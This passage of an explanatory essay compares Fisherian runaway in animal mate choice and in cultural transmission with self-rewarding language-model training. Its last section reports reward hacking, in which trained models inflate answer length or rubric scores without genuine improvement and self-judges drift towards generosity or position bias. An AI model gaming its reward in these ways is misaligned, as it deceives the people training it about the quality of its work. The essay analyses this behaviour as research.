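These explanations are hard to separate in sticklebacks. In *Female sticklebacks use male coloration in mate choice* (1990), Milinski and Bakker found that parasites dulled the males' red colour and that females used the colour to recognise males that had been infected. Under green light, which hid the red, females chose previously preferred males no more often than chance. A redder male might be a better father or might pass on resistance to parasites. Bakker's later correlation between redness and preference therefore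 comes from a species in which redness indicates something about a male's condition. Choosy mating links the genes for ornament and preference whatever the reason for the choice, which is why Mead and Arnold call the Fisher process a common denominator of the quantitative genetic models.

Eye span in stalk-eyed flies may also indicate genetic quality. Some males have an X chromosome that passes to more than half of their offspring, so they father mostly daughters. *Male eye span in stalk-eyed flies indicates genetic quality* (Wilkinson and colleagues, 1998) links wide eye spans to suppression of this effect. In *Correlated responses to long-term artificial sexual selection in stalk-eyed flies*, Wilkinson, Amitin and Johns found that 22 generations of selection on eye span also changed the sex ratio of the flies' offspring, so selection on an ornament can affect traits other than the ornament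 and the preference for it.

The evidence for good genes in guppies is weak. Herdegen-Radwan and colleagues found no significant differences between their high-orange and low-orange lines in juvenile survival, time to maturity or female fertility. They also cite Prokop and colleagues' *Meta-analysis suggests choosy females get sexy sons more than "good genes"* (2012), which found that, across 55 species, fathers' attractive traits did not predict such components of their offspring's fitness.

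Orange colouring might still indicate a male's vigour. *Orange is the new aphrodisiac* (University of British Columbia, 2025) describes how Wouter van der Bijl, Judith Mank and colleagues bred guppies for more orange over three generations. Males with more orange were up to twice as sexually active and courted females for longer. Herdegen-Radwan and colleagues had found no difference in courtship, so the link may depend on the population or the test. Sexual activity is also an ambiguous sign of quality, because a more active son might father more young without being any healthier.

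A preference may also be older than the ornament. In the sensory-bias explanation, females already respond strongly to some stimulus, perhaps because it helps them find food, and males evolve to exploit the response. If so, females should respond to the stimulus outside mating and favour the ornament even in populations where males lack it. Rodd and colleagues (2002) present evidence that the guppies' preference for orange began as a by-product of a general bias towards that colour. In the simplest version of the explanation, the preference is fixed, but it can start to evolve with the ornament once females choose mates by their ornaments.

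### Should the Fisher process be the default?

The ornithologist Richard Prum argues that biologists should treat the Fisher process as the null model of sexual selection, the explanation to keep until evidence rules it out. Honest signalling adds the assumption that an ornament tracks its bearer's quality, and Prum wants researchers to test that assumption before they accept it.

In *Darwin Versus Wallace*, Davis and Arnocky (2022) support this approach and complain that the theory of costly signals can accommodate almost any result. Males with more elaborate ornaments might be healthier because only fit males can grow them, or less healthy because growing them takes energy. Davis and Arnocky also think a reliable indicator of health should change little once it has evolved, whereas real ornaments are very diverse.

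Even the peacock is a doubtful example of an honest signal. Davis and Arnocky cite studies in which males with more eyespots on their trains mated more often and had larger offspring that survived better. But in another study, neither the number nor size of eyespots was related to body condition, and males with longer trains did better on one measure of immunity and worse on another. The train doesn't seem to slow the bird down, and its colours are inconspicuous to most mammals that hunt peacocks.

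Henshaw, Fromhage and Jones (2022), in *The evolution of mating preferences for genetic attractiveness and quality*, give reasons to expect that ornaments will usually carry information. They simulated ornaments that depended on a male's quality alongside arbitrary ones. Both kinds evolved, but females more often came to prefer those that revealed quality. Searching for mates reduced females' fertility. When all the ornaments were arbitrary, females largely stopped searching once the parameter controlling this reduction exceeded 0.0001, but they kept searching at values up to a hundred times higher when the ornaments depended on quality.

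These results are consistent with a considerable role for Fisher's process. Once informative ornaments had made searching for mates worthwhile, arbitrary ornaments could spread too, because females already comparing males could act on all their preferences. Attractive sons could also matter as much as healthy offspring in shaping preferences for informative ornaments. Henshaw and colleagues consider the explanations compatible and think their relative importance varies between species and over time.

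Prum's proposal usefully requires evidence of honest signalling, but failure to find that evidence does not show that Fisher's process occurred. Fisher's process requires a genetic correlation between preference and trait, or some substitute for it, and most studies have been too small to distinguish a weak correlation from none.

### Preferences shaped by the males around them

Bailey and Moore's 2012 model offers one such substitute. In it, a female's preference depends on the males she meets. In some populations of one field cricket species, for example, a mutation leaves males unable to sing. When more males carry the mutation, females develop in quieter surroundings, so male genes alter the experience that shapes the females' choices.

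This mechanism can start a runaway as well as strengthen one. Suppose hens are indifferent to tail length and the average tail is one unit shorter than the length best for survival. With the values used for Lande's model, natural selection lengthens the tail by 0.025 units in one generation. If each extra unit of tail length raises the preference by 0.4 through experience, the preference rises by 0.01 even though the genetic covariance is zero. Longer tails now bring a slight mating advantage, and the hens' choices begin to create a genetic covariance that adds to the effect of experience.

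Bailey and Moore suggest that this could explain why elaborate ornaments are common while measured genetic correlations are often weak or absent. Their result is theoretical, and in 2012 they knew of only three studies that had estimated the strength of such social effects in sexual selection. The usual experiments are poorly suited to detecting these effects. Bakker reared brothers and sisters apart, and Herdegen-Radwan and colleagues kept young males and females out of each other's sight. This helps isolate genetic coupling but removes much of the experience through which males could have shaped females' preferences. To detect social coupling, researchers would have to raise related females among different males and compare their later choices. Females may also copy one another's choices, which would make preference partly cultural.

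Honest signals, sensory biases and unchanging relative preferences can all produce extreme ornaments without runaway. Stronger evidence for runaway comes from changing the ornament and finding that the preference changes with it, as Wilkinson and Reillo did in flies and Herdegen-Radwan and colleagues did in guppies. Researchers would still need to show that the new preference drives the ornament further, but in the guppies, the males that won did so regardless of which females they met.

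## Runaway and conformity in cultural transmission

Preferences can also spread by copying, without genetic inheritance. People learn from parents, friends and strangers what to wear, how to speak and whom to admire, and some animals learn from others which mates to choose. Two accounts of such copying are easy to confuse because both explain how a group can become committed to a trait of no practical use. In one, learners look for successful people to copy, and a sign of success and the preference for it can become more extreme together. In the other, learners copy the majority. Boyd and Richerson (1985) treated the two in separate chapters of *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, and only the first resembles Fisher's process.

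### Copying people who look successful

A young farmer often can't tell which of a neighbour's habits produce good harvests. It is easier to find someone who seems successful and copy that person's habits in general. Boyd and Richerson use the term indirect bias for cases where learners choose whom to copy by a visible marker, then pick up other traits from the same person. *Principles of Human Ecology* (Richerson, Borgerhoff Mulder and Vila, 2001) gives an example from Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts. Most islanders depended on tourism but admired the few remaining fishermen for their independence, and gradually adopted their pronunciation, largely without noticing.

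Runaway becomes possible when learners copy both the marker and the taste for it. In Boyd and Richerson's model, children first learn both from their parents. As adolescents, they shift their marker and taste towards those of other adults, giving most weight to adults whose marker appeals to the taste they learned at home. Natural selection then favours people whose marker is close to its most useful value.

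Choosing a role model links a marker with the taste for it, just as choosing a mate does. For instance, young people who learned at home to admire large yams pick role models who grow them and often start growing them too, so the same people tend to have both the taste and the practice. If growers of large yams then attract more imitators, admiration for large yams also spreads.

Like Lande's model, this one has a stable outcome and a runaway one. If indirect bias affects the taste only weakly compared with the forces acting on the marker, which include people's own judgment of what works, the taste settles at the useful value. If indirect bias is stronger than those forces, the marker and the taste run away together. Small initial differences determine whether they move towards extravagance or austerity.

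Runaway could also be easier in culture than in mate choice. Everyone can both display the marker and use it to choose whom to imitate, and a single admired person can have thousands of imitators. Richerson and colleagues expect the most extreme displays from people such as media stars, who reach large audiences but give their imitators no material help.

### Giant yams on Pohnpei

Boyd and Richerson's best-known candidate for cultural runaway comes from Pohnpei (formerly spelled Ponape), a Pacific island where men compete to bring the largest yams to their chiefs' feasts. Richerson and colleagues take the details from a 1948 account by the anthropologist William Bascom. A prize yam could be nine feet long and three feet across, and take a dozen men to carry. Families grew special varieties by laborious methods that yielded far less food for the effort than ordinary farming. Breadfruit, coconuts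 and ordinary yams earned a man little credit, but a giant yam showed ability, hard work and generosity, and chiefs promoted men who brought them regularly. The custom has lasted. Google Arts & Culture's *Pohnpeian Ceremonial Yam Feast* includes a 2015 photograph of men carrying a large yam tied to a pole.

The proposed runaway begins with young men copying neighbours who grew somewhat larger yams, which was sensible because those neighbours may once have been better farmers. By copying them, the young men also learned to judge farmers by the size of their yams. As more people judged this way, growing a few enormous yams for display became a good way to win respect. The men who did it attracted more imitators, who adopted both the practice and the standard. Eventually, yam size could earn respect even if it no longer indicated how much food a man could produce.

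Bascom documented the competition but not this history, and Richerson and colleagues offer the runaway interpretation only conditionally. Their main alternative is the handicap hypothesis, a version of honest signalling. A mediocre farmer can produce a fairly large yam by fussing over one small patch, but only a very skilled one can repeatedly grow the largest on the island. Yam size would then still be a reliable sign of skill, even if competing used up most of the benefit of that skill. They also report that theorists disagree about whether runaway can survive when the marker places a realistic burden on those who carry it, because in some models that burden makes the correlation between marker and taste collapse.

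A simpler possibility is that chiefs have always rewarded whoever brought the largest yam. Because this preference is open-ended, it could drive yams to the limit of what farmers can grow even if the preference itself never became stronger. *Strange Feast*, a study of identity on the island, describes men competing to win and keep titles, which would be reason enough to grow bigger yams. Evidence for runaway would have to show that islanders once cared less about size and came to care more by copying the men who grew prize yams.

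Richerson and colleagues use the pronunciation of *r* in New York as a simpler example. Middle-class New Yorkers traditionally dropped the *r* in words such as "fourth" and "floor", but they associated pronouncing it with higher status. According to the linguist William Labov, those keenest to sound upper-class overshot, using more *r* than the upper class did. The next generation started from this higher level and overshot again. In England, where the middle class associates dropping the *r* with higher status, pronunciation has moved the other way. The direction therefore seems arbitrary, as in Lande's model, but the preference may not have grown. If speakers in every generation want to sound a little more like the people just above them, they have a fixed relative preference, and the change ends when they pronounce every *r*.

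The biologist John Maynard Smith raised a broader doubt in his 1986 review of Boyd and Richerson's book for The New York Review of Books. He argued that genetic theory can rule many things out because mutations don't aim at improvement, parents don't pass on what they have learned, and offspring inherit equally from two parents and from nobody else. But people invent things deliberately, teach what they have learned, and can learn from anyone, so a theory of culture rules out much less. That also makes it easier to fit a runaway explanation to an extravagant custom after the fact.

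### Following the majority

Conformist transmission means copying the majority more often than its share of the population would predict. Suppose 60% of a village wears red hats and the rest wear blue. A newcomer who copies one villager at random has a 60% chance of choosing red, whereas a conformist has a higher chance. If *p* is the share wearing red now and *p'* is the share after the next round of copying, Boyd and Richerson's formula is

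p' = p + D·p·(1 − p)·(2p − 1)

D is the strength of conformity. When D is 0, people copy at random and the share stays the same on average. When D is 1, the formula describes learners who each look at three random people and copy the majority. The last factor is positive if red is the majority and negative if it is the minority, so the more common colour gains whenever D is above 0.

With D at 0.3 and red at 0.6, the change is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.0144, so red rises to 0.6144. If red starts at 0.4, it falls by the same amount, to 0.3856. After ten rounds, red is at about 0.83 in the first village and 0.17 in the second, and after twenty rounds it is at 0.99 and 0.01. The villages end up with different customs only because they started on different sides of one half, even if neither colour is better.

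*Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* uses a different formula, in which the majority variant takes over even when conformity is so weak that learners would follow a 60% majority only about 61% of the time. With more than two variants, one can win without starting with a majority. According to *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, if conformists each observe three role models, the variant that is most common at the start displaces all the others.

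Conformity can therefore lock in an arbitrary trait, but it cannot make the trait more extreme. The formula only changes the shares of variants that already exist, and once everyone has the same one, the factor p·(1 − p) is zero and change stops. If farmers grow yams of either 10 or 20 kilograms, conformity will lead them all to grow one of those sizes, but never a yam of 30. A farmer who did grow one would be alone, so conformists would be especially unlikely to copy him. Escalation requires both a source of larger yams and a preference for them. Conformity might help by spreading and protecting a taste for the largest yam, whatever its size, but that taste would drive the increase.

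Conformity is also hard to detect. Researchers usually plot the chance of adopting a behaviour against the share of the population that already has it, and look for an S-shaped curve. In simulations, Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, obtained such curves without any conformist bias. One appeared when everyone copied at random from the same five members of a population of 100. Another appeared when everyone liked one variant better, so a shared preference can look like conformity. The paper found convincing experiments in which people followed majorities disproportionately, but the participants saw on a computer screen how many others had chosen each option. Attempts to find the same bias in everyday settings had mostly failed.

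### Fruit flies that copy each other's choices

Danchin, Noebel and colleagues (2018), in *Cultural flies*, tested whether copying could sustain a tradition in fruit flies. A young female watched through glass while another female mated with a male of one colour, green or pink, and rejected a male of the other. The observer then tended to choose males of the same colour as the one that had mated. In lecture slides on the work, Danchin reports that the flies remembered what they had learned for at least 24 hours and that three-day-old females also learned from 14-day-old ones. Since larvae take about 11 days to develop, a preference could pass from one generation to the next.

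To test for conformity, the researchers surrounded observers with five or six demonstrations at once. In different trials, 60%, 67%, 83% or all of the demonstrators chose the same colour, with an even split as the control. The majority chose green in some trials and pink in others, which helps distinguish conformity from a preference for one colour.

These tests mattered because the flies copied unreliably. The researchers' simulations used a copying index of 0.68, meaning that an observer chose the demonstrated colour 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Suppose every female starts out choosing pink. If each observer copies one random demonstrator with this reliability, the share choosing pink falls to 68% in the next round, then to 56% and 52%, and the tradition soon disappears. If each observer instead follows the majority with the same reliability, about 68% choose pink in every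 round. With 100 observers, pink would lose its majority by chance only about once in 16,000 rounds. In the researchers' own simulations, which ran for 100,000 rounds with 100 observers, no traditions emerged without conformity, but with it some lasted up to 20,000 rounds.

Danchin and colleagues concluded that the flies were conformist. Science 2.0's *Do Drosophila, commonly called fruit flies, have culture?* reports a perfect match between the simulations and real chains in which observers became the next demonstrators. But the very long traditions exist only in simulations, and they depend on how the flies respond to narrow majorities. With a 60% majority, an observer that followed the majority would choose its colour 68% of the time, compared with about 54% for one that copied a random demonstrator.

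Thornquist and Crickmore argued in a published comment that systematic experimental error might explain the results. In *Response to Comment on "Cultural flies"*, Pocheville, Noebel and colleagues (2019) replied that this criticism was based on mistaken analyses, and they stood by the original conclusion. Independently repeating the majority tests would be the most direct way to settle the disagreement.

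Even if the original conclusion is right, the flies did not show runaway. Females copied a preference, but the males' colours were artificial, so their sons could not inherit them. A preference for pink might therefore persist for thousands of rounds without males becoming any pinker.

### Why fashions fall as well as rise

When a fashion spreads, people copy both the trait and the taste for it, as in indirect bias, but the fashion usually rises and then falls. *The Logic of Fashion Cycles* (Acerbi, Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2012) explains this with a model in which a person may have a trait, such as a hairstyle, and may like it whether or not they have it. People meet in pairs, and one may copy the other in having or lacking the hairstyle or the taste for it. Those who like the hairstyle are more likely to copy someone who wears it.

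The hairstyle spreads quickly while many people like it and few have it. Once it is common, the liking starts to decline, because people who like the hairstyle are more easily influenced by its wearers, including those who are indifferent to it. Suppose Ann and Ben both wear the hairstyle, but only Ann likes it. Because she likes what she sees, she might have a 60% chance of taking on Ben's indifference, while he has only a 20% chance of taking on her liking. Over many such meetings, more people lose the liking than gain it. Wearers then attract fewer imitators, and those who no longer care for the hairstyle abandon it when they meet people who never had it. In this model, even a trait that starts out common disappears quickly unless enough people like it from the start, so heavy promotion alone can't create a lasting fashion.

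The simple model assumes an initial liking and cannot explain where it comes from. Acerbi and colleagues therefore simulated many traits at once, with preferences ranging from strong dislike to strong liking. In this model, a preference could spread if the people who held it were influential for other reasons. On average, changes in preference for a trait preceded changes in its popularity by about a fifth of the trait's lifetime.

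The simulations also reproduced a pattern in real fashions. Among American first names and 154 dog breeds registered with the American Kennel Club between 1926 and 2005, those that became popular quickly also tended to lose popularity quickly. A model of purely random copying did not produce this pattern. A model in which high-status people abandon whatever low-status people copy did produce it, but could not account for long-lasting favourites such as the name Mary, though Acerbi and colleagues accept that a more elaborate status model might fit better. Apriasz, Krueger and colleagues (2016), in *The Hunt Opinion Model*, studied recurring cycles with "followers", who conform to everyone, and "snobs", who conform to one another and do the opposite of the followers. Records of names and dogs show what people chose but not how much they liked it, so they are only indirect evidence that copied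 preferences drive the cycle.

Lande's model escalates because the success of the trait strengthens the preference. A hen keeps the taste she was born with, and when long-tailed males father more chicks, genes for the taste spread too. In the fashion model, a taste can disappear during its holder's lifetime, and having it makes the holder easier to influence, even by people who don't share it. Once the trait is common, its success therefore weakens the preference. A preference also weakens in Lande's framework if choosing lowers survival or fertility, but in the fashion model the copying itself weakens it.

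The kind of trait also affects how far a runaway can go. People in the fashion model either have the hairstyle or don't, so even a lasting preference could only spread it to everyone, much as in the genetic model with two genes. Skirt lengths and yam sizes have no such built-in limit, and could escalate if people who copied a more extreme version also learned to want an even more extreme one.

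## Self-rewarding models from Meta's 2024 experiments to production use

In January 2024, Yuan and colleagues described the experiment that introduced self-rewarding training. They started with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, and trained it to imitate 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. They then ran two rounds in which the model wrote answers, scored them and was trained to favor the highest-scoring ones over the lowest-scoring ones. Answer length, which has no built-in limit, more than doubled during the experiment.

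The judging prompt allowed up to five points, the first for relevance. The fifth was only for an expert answer "without extraneous information", so the written criteria discouraged padding. The model scored every answer three times, and training used the average scores.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length (characters) | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
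| Before self-scored training | 9.94% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| After one round | 15.38% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 20.44% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The win rate is based on GPT-4's comparisons of the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 prompts. The last column gives the share of pairs of human-written answers that the model ranked in the same order as human raters did.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the win rate may partly reflect length, because judges tend to rate longer answers more highly. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves also preferred the later models' answers, so the gain was not limited to GPT-4's judgments, though length can sway people too.

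The trait here is answer length, which clearly grew. The judge's agreement with people also rose, by three percentage points, although the two rounds included no new examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model became better at following instructions in general, including instructions to judge. Training on answers can therefore change how the model judges. But a judge can agree with people more often without favouring length more strongly, so these figures don't show whether the preference for length grew.

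Answers grew by 460 characters in the first round and by 1,000 in the second. A runaway would produce this acceleration, but so could a constant preference, because the second round used more pairs of answers (6,942, compared with 3,964) and started from a model that already wrote longer answers.

### Training the judge as well

In that experiment, judging improved only as a by-product. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, released in July 2024 by researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, describes a way to train judging directly. The model takes on a third role, the meta-judge, in which it compares two of its own judgements of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. Training then makes judgements like the preferred one more likely, as it does with answers.

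The researchers ran four rounds with Llama 3 8B, a smaller model that could already follow instructions. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer 11 times. The first two rounds trained both writing and judging, and the last two trained only writing. In the GPT-4 Turbo comparison, corrected for length, the model's win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Ordinary self-rewarding in the same set-up reached 35.5%.

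To keep answers from growing longer, the researchers changed how they chose the training pairs. Suppose the seven answers to a prompt score between 3 and 5, and the length setting is 0.4. The method takes the shortest answer that scores at least 4.2 as the preferred one and the longest that scores 3.8 or less as the rejected one. At a setting of 0, it chooses both by score alone.

| Round of meta-rewarding | Length setting | Average answer length (characters) |
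|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 1,943 |
| 1 | 0, with preferred answers capped at 2,500 characters | 1,949 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 2,001 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 2,064 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 2,003 |
| 4, alternative run | 0.3 | 2,127 |
| 4, alternative run | 0 | 2,212 |

Length control is an outside constraint that counters the effect of the judge's preference for long answers without removing the preference. Answers in the fourth round grew by 148 characters without length control and shrank by 61 with its strongest setting.

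At settings of about 0.3, answers lengthened by 52 characters in the second round, and by 63 in both the third round and the alternative fourth. A strengthening preference for length should have produced larger and larger increases, so the preference seems to have stayed fairly constant. This is weak evidence, because the researchers also varied the amount of training between rounds.

Self-rewarding does not always lengthen answers much, even with the length-control setting at 0. The ordinary self-rewarding run used that setting for its first three rounds, with the same cap on preferred answers in at least the first round. Its answers averaged 1,943 characters at the start and 1,967 after the third round. In the fourth round, the average reached 2,063 without length control and 2,005 with a setting of 0.1.

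### A more generous judge

Training the judge made its scores rise. The researchers had it score answers from the original Llama 3 model, so any change had to come from the judge. After two rounds of training, the average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5.

A judge can become more generous without favouring any trait more strongly. If scores for long answers rise from 4.2 to 4.8 and scores for short ones rise from 4.0 to 4.6, the long ones still win by 0.2, and training selects the same pairs. Generosity becomes a problem when scores crowd near the maximum, because the judge can no longer separate good answers from better ones. The paper reports this problem, although the judge partly offset it by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, despite instructions to use whole numbers.

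The meta-judge changed even more. When two judgements scored the same answer differently, it chose the higher-scoring one 63% of the time before training and 98% after one round. It also developed a bias towards whichever judgement came first. When the scores were equal, it chose the first judgement 48% of the time before training and 88% after. Across all comparisons, that rate rose from 44% to 68%.

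A judgement is text that training can select, so the score it gives can be treated as a trait and the meta-judge's preference for high scores as the matching preference. Both grew in one model over the same period, which is the closest Meta's experiments came to runaway. They still fall short of the full test, because a meta-judge with a constant 63% preference for high scores would also have pushed scores up, and the researchers did not repeat the training with the original meta-judge frozen. The meta-judge's two versions may also have compared different judgements, since each round generated new ones. Scores could not rise above 5 in any case.

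The bias towards the first position is a change in preference with no matching trait. The researchers chose the order and showed each pair both ways round, so no style of judging could make a judgement more likely to come first. The bias could make training noisier, but it could not drive a trait to extremes.

Training the judge did not lastingly improve its agreement with people either. On human-written answers, its agreement with human rankings started at 63.2%, fell to 57.7% after the first round, rose to 66.6% after the second and ended at 63.0%. The model practised judging on its own answers, and the paper suggests that these had become too different from human ones.

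### Longer answers under a fixed judge

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also reports a test that replaced the model's verdicts with those of Starling-RM-34B, a separate reward model trained on preference rankings from GPT-4. After one round, the length-corrected win rate was 24.6%, against 27.9% for the self-judging model. The paper suggests that Starling may have favoured long answers.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds with the same reward model, whose weights, and therefore preference, stayed fixed. The trained model's answers averaged 1,376 characters at the start and about 5,600 after the third round, which Liu and colleagues describe as roughly three times the length of GPT-4's. When asked why the moon is visible during the day, a model from the study produced a numbered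 list with headings such as "Phases of the Moon" and "Atmospheric Scattering".

That is a larger increase than Yuan and colleagues saw in a model that judged itself. Answers can thus quadruple in length with no change in the judge. The two experiments used different models, judges and prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that fixed judges lead to longer answers than self-judging does.

Part of the apparent gain also came from longer answers. The model won 57.6% of comparisons with GPT-4, but only 45.5% after correction for length. On Arena-Hard, which has harder questions, its win rate was 18.1%, down from 22.1% after one round of ordinary DPO.

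Liu and colleagues then added a length penalty to DPO so that the policy learns less from pairs in which the longer answer was preferred. For each pair, training subtracts the rejected answer's length in tokens from the preferred answer's, multiplies the result by 0.02, and adds it to the measure of how strongly the policy already favours the preferred answer. At the start of a round, a pair of equally long answers has half the maximum effect on the weights. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer, the effect falls to about 0.12 of the maximum, and if it is 100 tokens shorter, the effect rises to about 0.88.

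They left this penalty out of the first round and used the same coefficient in the next two. Average length was 2,058 characters after the first round, 1,938 after the second and 2,045 after the third. A constant penalty was enough to keep length roughly stable, as expected with a fixed preference.

### Two preferences in one model

Researchers can compare two preferences in a self-judging model trained with DPO. One is expressed in the verdicts it gives when prompted to judge answers. The other is implicit in what it has learned to write. If training has raised the probability of one answer more than another's, relative to the reference model, the model has in effect learned to prefer the first. If shared weights coupled writing and judging tightly, the two preferences should usually agree.

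Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared the two preferences in Mistral-7B, another open model, over three rounds of self-rewarding. On new pairs of answers, the preferences disagreed 49.5% of the time in the first round, 50.3% in the second and 52.5% in the third, about as often as they would by chance. This is hard to reconcile with strong coupling, at least in a model of this size.

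The prompted judge may have been unreliable. Zhou and colleagues also tested pairs on which the model had already trained, where its implicit preference should closely match the labels from the previous round's judge. The current judge's verdicts differed from that implicit preference on 48% to 50% of those pairs, so they must often have contradicted the earlier labels too. If the verdicts were mostly noise, they would be a poor measure of coupling and would be unlikely to push length or any other trait steadily in one direction.

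Zhou and colleagues' remedy was to penalise disagreement between the two preferences during training and to use only the pairs on which both agreed. They report a 14% improvement in the length-corrected win rate. The method deliberately strengthens the coupling, so what the model learns to write also shapes what it favours as a judge. Greater consistency could therefore make it easier to reinforce a shared bias as well as a shared improvement. To reduce the risk of a bias towards length, Zhou and colleagues subtracted a penalty for longer answers from both preferences.

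### What the convergence theorem covers

If a model's judgements keep changing with its writing, repeated training might never settle. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that the training converges under certain assumptions. In their theorem, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model would write it, whereas in Meta's experiments the reward came from the model's verdict in response to a judging prompt.

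With this reward, a model's preference for an answer depends entirely on how likely it is to write that answer, so the two are completely coupled. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the penalty coefficient β is 1. In each round, the best policy under the KL penalty squares the current probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. The leading answer goes from 50% to 66% after one round, 87% after two and 98% after three.

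Each gain in an answer's probability raises its reward, which produces the next gain. The result resembles conformist transmission more than runaway. The leading answer takes over because it started ahead, whatever its quality, and change stops once it has nearly all the probability. The theorem also assumes that every possible answer has the same number of tokens, so it cannot describe answers growing longer.

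What Fu and colleagues guarantee is confidence. After T rounds with n pairs of answers each, the share of prompts on which the model gives its favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most of the order of

1/(γ·δ·√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ ÷ (1 + √(n·c))^((T − 1)/2)]

Here c is the lowest probability the model gives its top answer, on any prompt and in any round, and γ measures the smallest lead the top answer has over the runner-up. Both must stay above zero. The starting model affects the result through κ₀, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of that model's top answer. If that probability is 1 in 100 on every prompt, κ₀ is 100. The proof also requires a small β and a range of possible models that includes the ideal result of the update.

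Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor start, because the term containing κ₀ shrinks exponentially as T grows. Their bound supports this less well than it appears to. Their definition of c also covers the starting model, so κ₀ can never exceed 1/c. Even after one round, the shrinking term is therefore no larger than the constant term, and further rounds can at most halve the bound. Using more pairs per round would tighten it much more.

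A model can satisfy the theorem by becoming certain of a bad answer. The result also has limited relevance to a judge that answers a separate prompt, because the two kinds of preference can diverge, as they did in Mistral-7B.

### Self-judging in production

DeepSeek was using self-judging in a released model by the end of 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the model gave itself feedback on open-ended questions. On RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the better of two answers, V3 scored 87.0%, about the same as the best versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that DeepSeek tested. A majority vote over six verdicts raised this to 89.6%. Voting reduces random errors but not a bias that all six verdicts share.

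The Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI made self-judging a regular part of reinforcement learning for its Kimi K2 model in 2025. Moonshot's announcement describes the model as its own critic on tasks such as writing a research report, where no program can check the result. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) reports that most earlier attempts to use models for such judgements had run into reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds ways to raise its score without doing what its designers wanted.

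According to *Kimi K2*, an online summary of the technical report, Moonshot first used a mix of public and in-house preference data to teach the model to judge. During reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, then compares them in pairs against rubrics (lists of criteria), some of which were annotated by people. The resulting ranking provides the reward.

Moonshot also keeps training the critic on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and competition programming. The current model attempts these tasks, a program checks which attempts succeeded, and the critic learns from the results. This anchors the critic, because the program's standard stays the same however the model's writing changes. Using fresh attempts also keeps the critic's training close to the kind of answers it has to judge.

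Training on checkable tasks probably keeps some preferences from drifting better than others. If a critic starts to favour wrong proofs, its judgements will conflict with the checker's, and training can correct it. But a growing preference for ornate essays may never be exposed by a checkable task. Whether training on mathematics also keeps judgements of prose stable depends on how much the two kinds of judging have in common.

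Rubrics can have a fixed bias of their own. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments on medical and scientific questions. With weak judges, the policy's scores rose without a matching improvement in the grades given by a panel of stronger models. Better judges reduced this problem, but answers still became more complete and less concise, less relevant and less accurate. Many rubric items award points for including something, so adding material can raise the score even if the judge applies the rubric correctly.

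DeepSeek has since combined writing and judging more closely. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the policy itself acts as the reward model on tasks that are hard to check, scoring answers against rubrics. Reinforcement learning trains its judging along with its writing, so the judge can change during training, as in the DeepMind experiment on moral argument. DeepSeek says this needs only a small set of varied human annotations. It calls the resulting scores "highly robust", but its description of the method gives no measurements of how the judge's preferences changed.

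Other parts of DeepSeek's training could limit a runaway. DeepSeek applies different length penalties to the model's different reasoning modes, which discourages one obvious trait, length, whatever the judge prefers. It also trains separate specialists for different domains, then trains a final model to match the next-token probabilities of more than ten of them. This last stage involves no judging, so preference and trait cannot reinforce each other there, but a habit a specialist has already acquired could still pass to the final model.

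### Comparing a changing judge with a frozen one

Two experiments from 2026 directly compared changing judges with frozen ones. One of them, *RLVP*, trained AI agents to follow rules such as reading a file before overwriting it. When every attempt at a task failed, the agents couldn't learn from success, but they still learned to follow the rules from a simple program that detected violations. They learned nothing from a critic that was the same model as the agent, even though it caught every violation. A frozen critic failed in the same way. *RLVP* therefore attributes the failure to the critic's false alarms, which occurred about 6% of the time, rather than to its changing weights.

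In the other experiment, a changing judge helped. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained three models together: a challenger that writes tasks, a solver that answers them and a judge that scores the answers. They worried that a judge trained on its own scores would reinforce its biases, so they trained it on labels that did not depend on those scores.

They obtained labels in two ways. In some pairs, the solver's answer counts as better than the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer well. In others, the challenger splits a task into smaller ones, the solver answers each, and the challenger combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the solver's direct attempt at the whole task.

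These labels were independent of the judge's scores but not always right. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, a model from outside the loop, compare the answers in each pair. In the first round, it rated the solver's answer above the challenger's in 88% of cases, as the labels did, but rated the combined answer above the single attempt in only 21%. By the later rounds, these figures were about 66% and 70–80%. The solver had become good enough at the smaller tasks that combining its answers usually gave a better result than a single attempt.

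When the judge changed with the policy, a model with 4 billion weights improved through all ten rounds. With a frozen judge, performance kept pace for about three rounds and then levelled off, finishing 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. Chu and colleagues think the solver had reached the limit of what the frozen judge could distinguish. A judge that changes with the policy can therefore improve training, and rising scores under such a judge do not necessarily indicate runaway.

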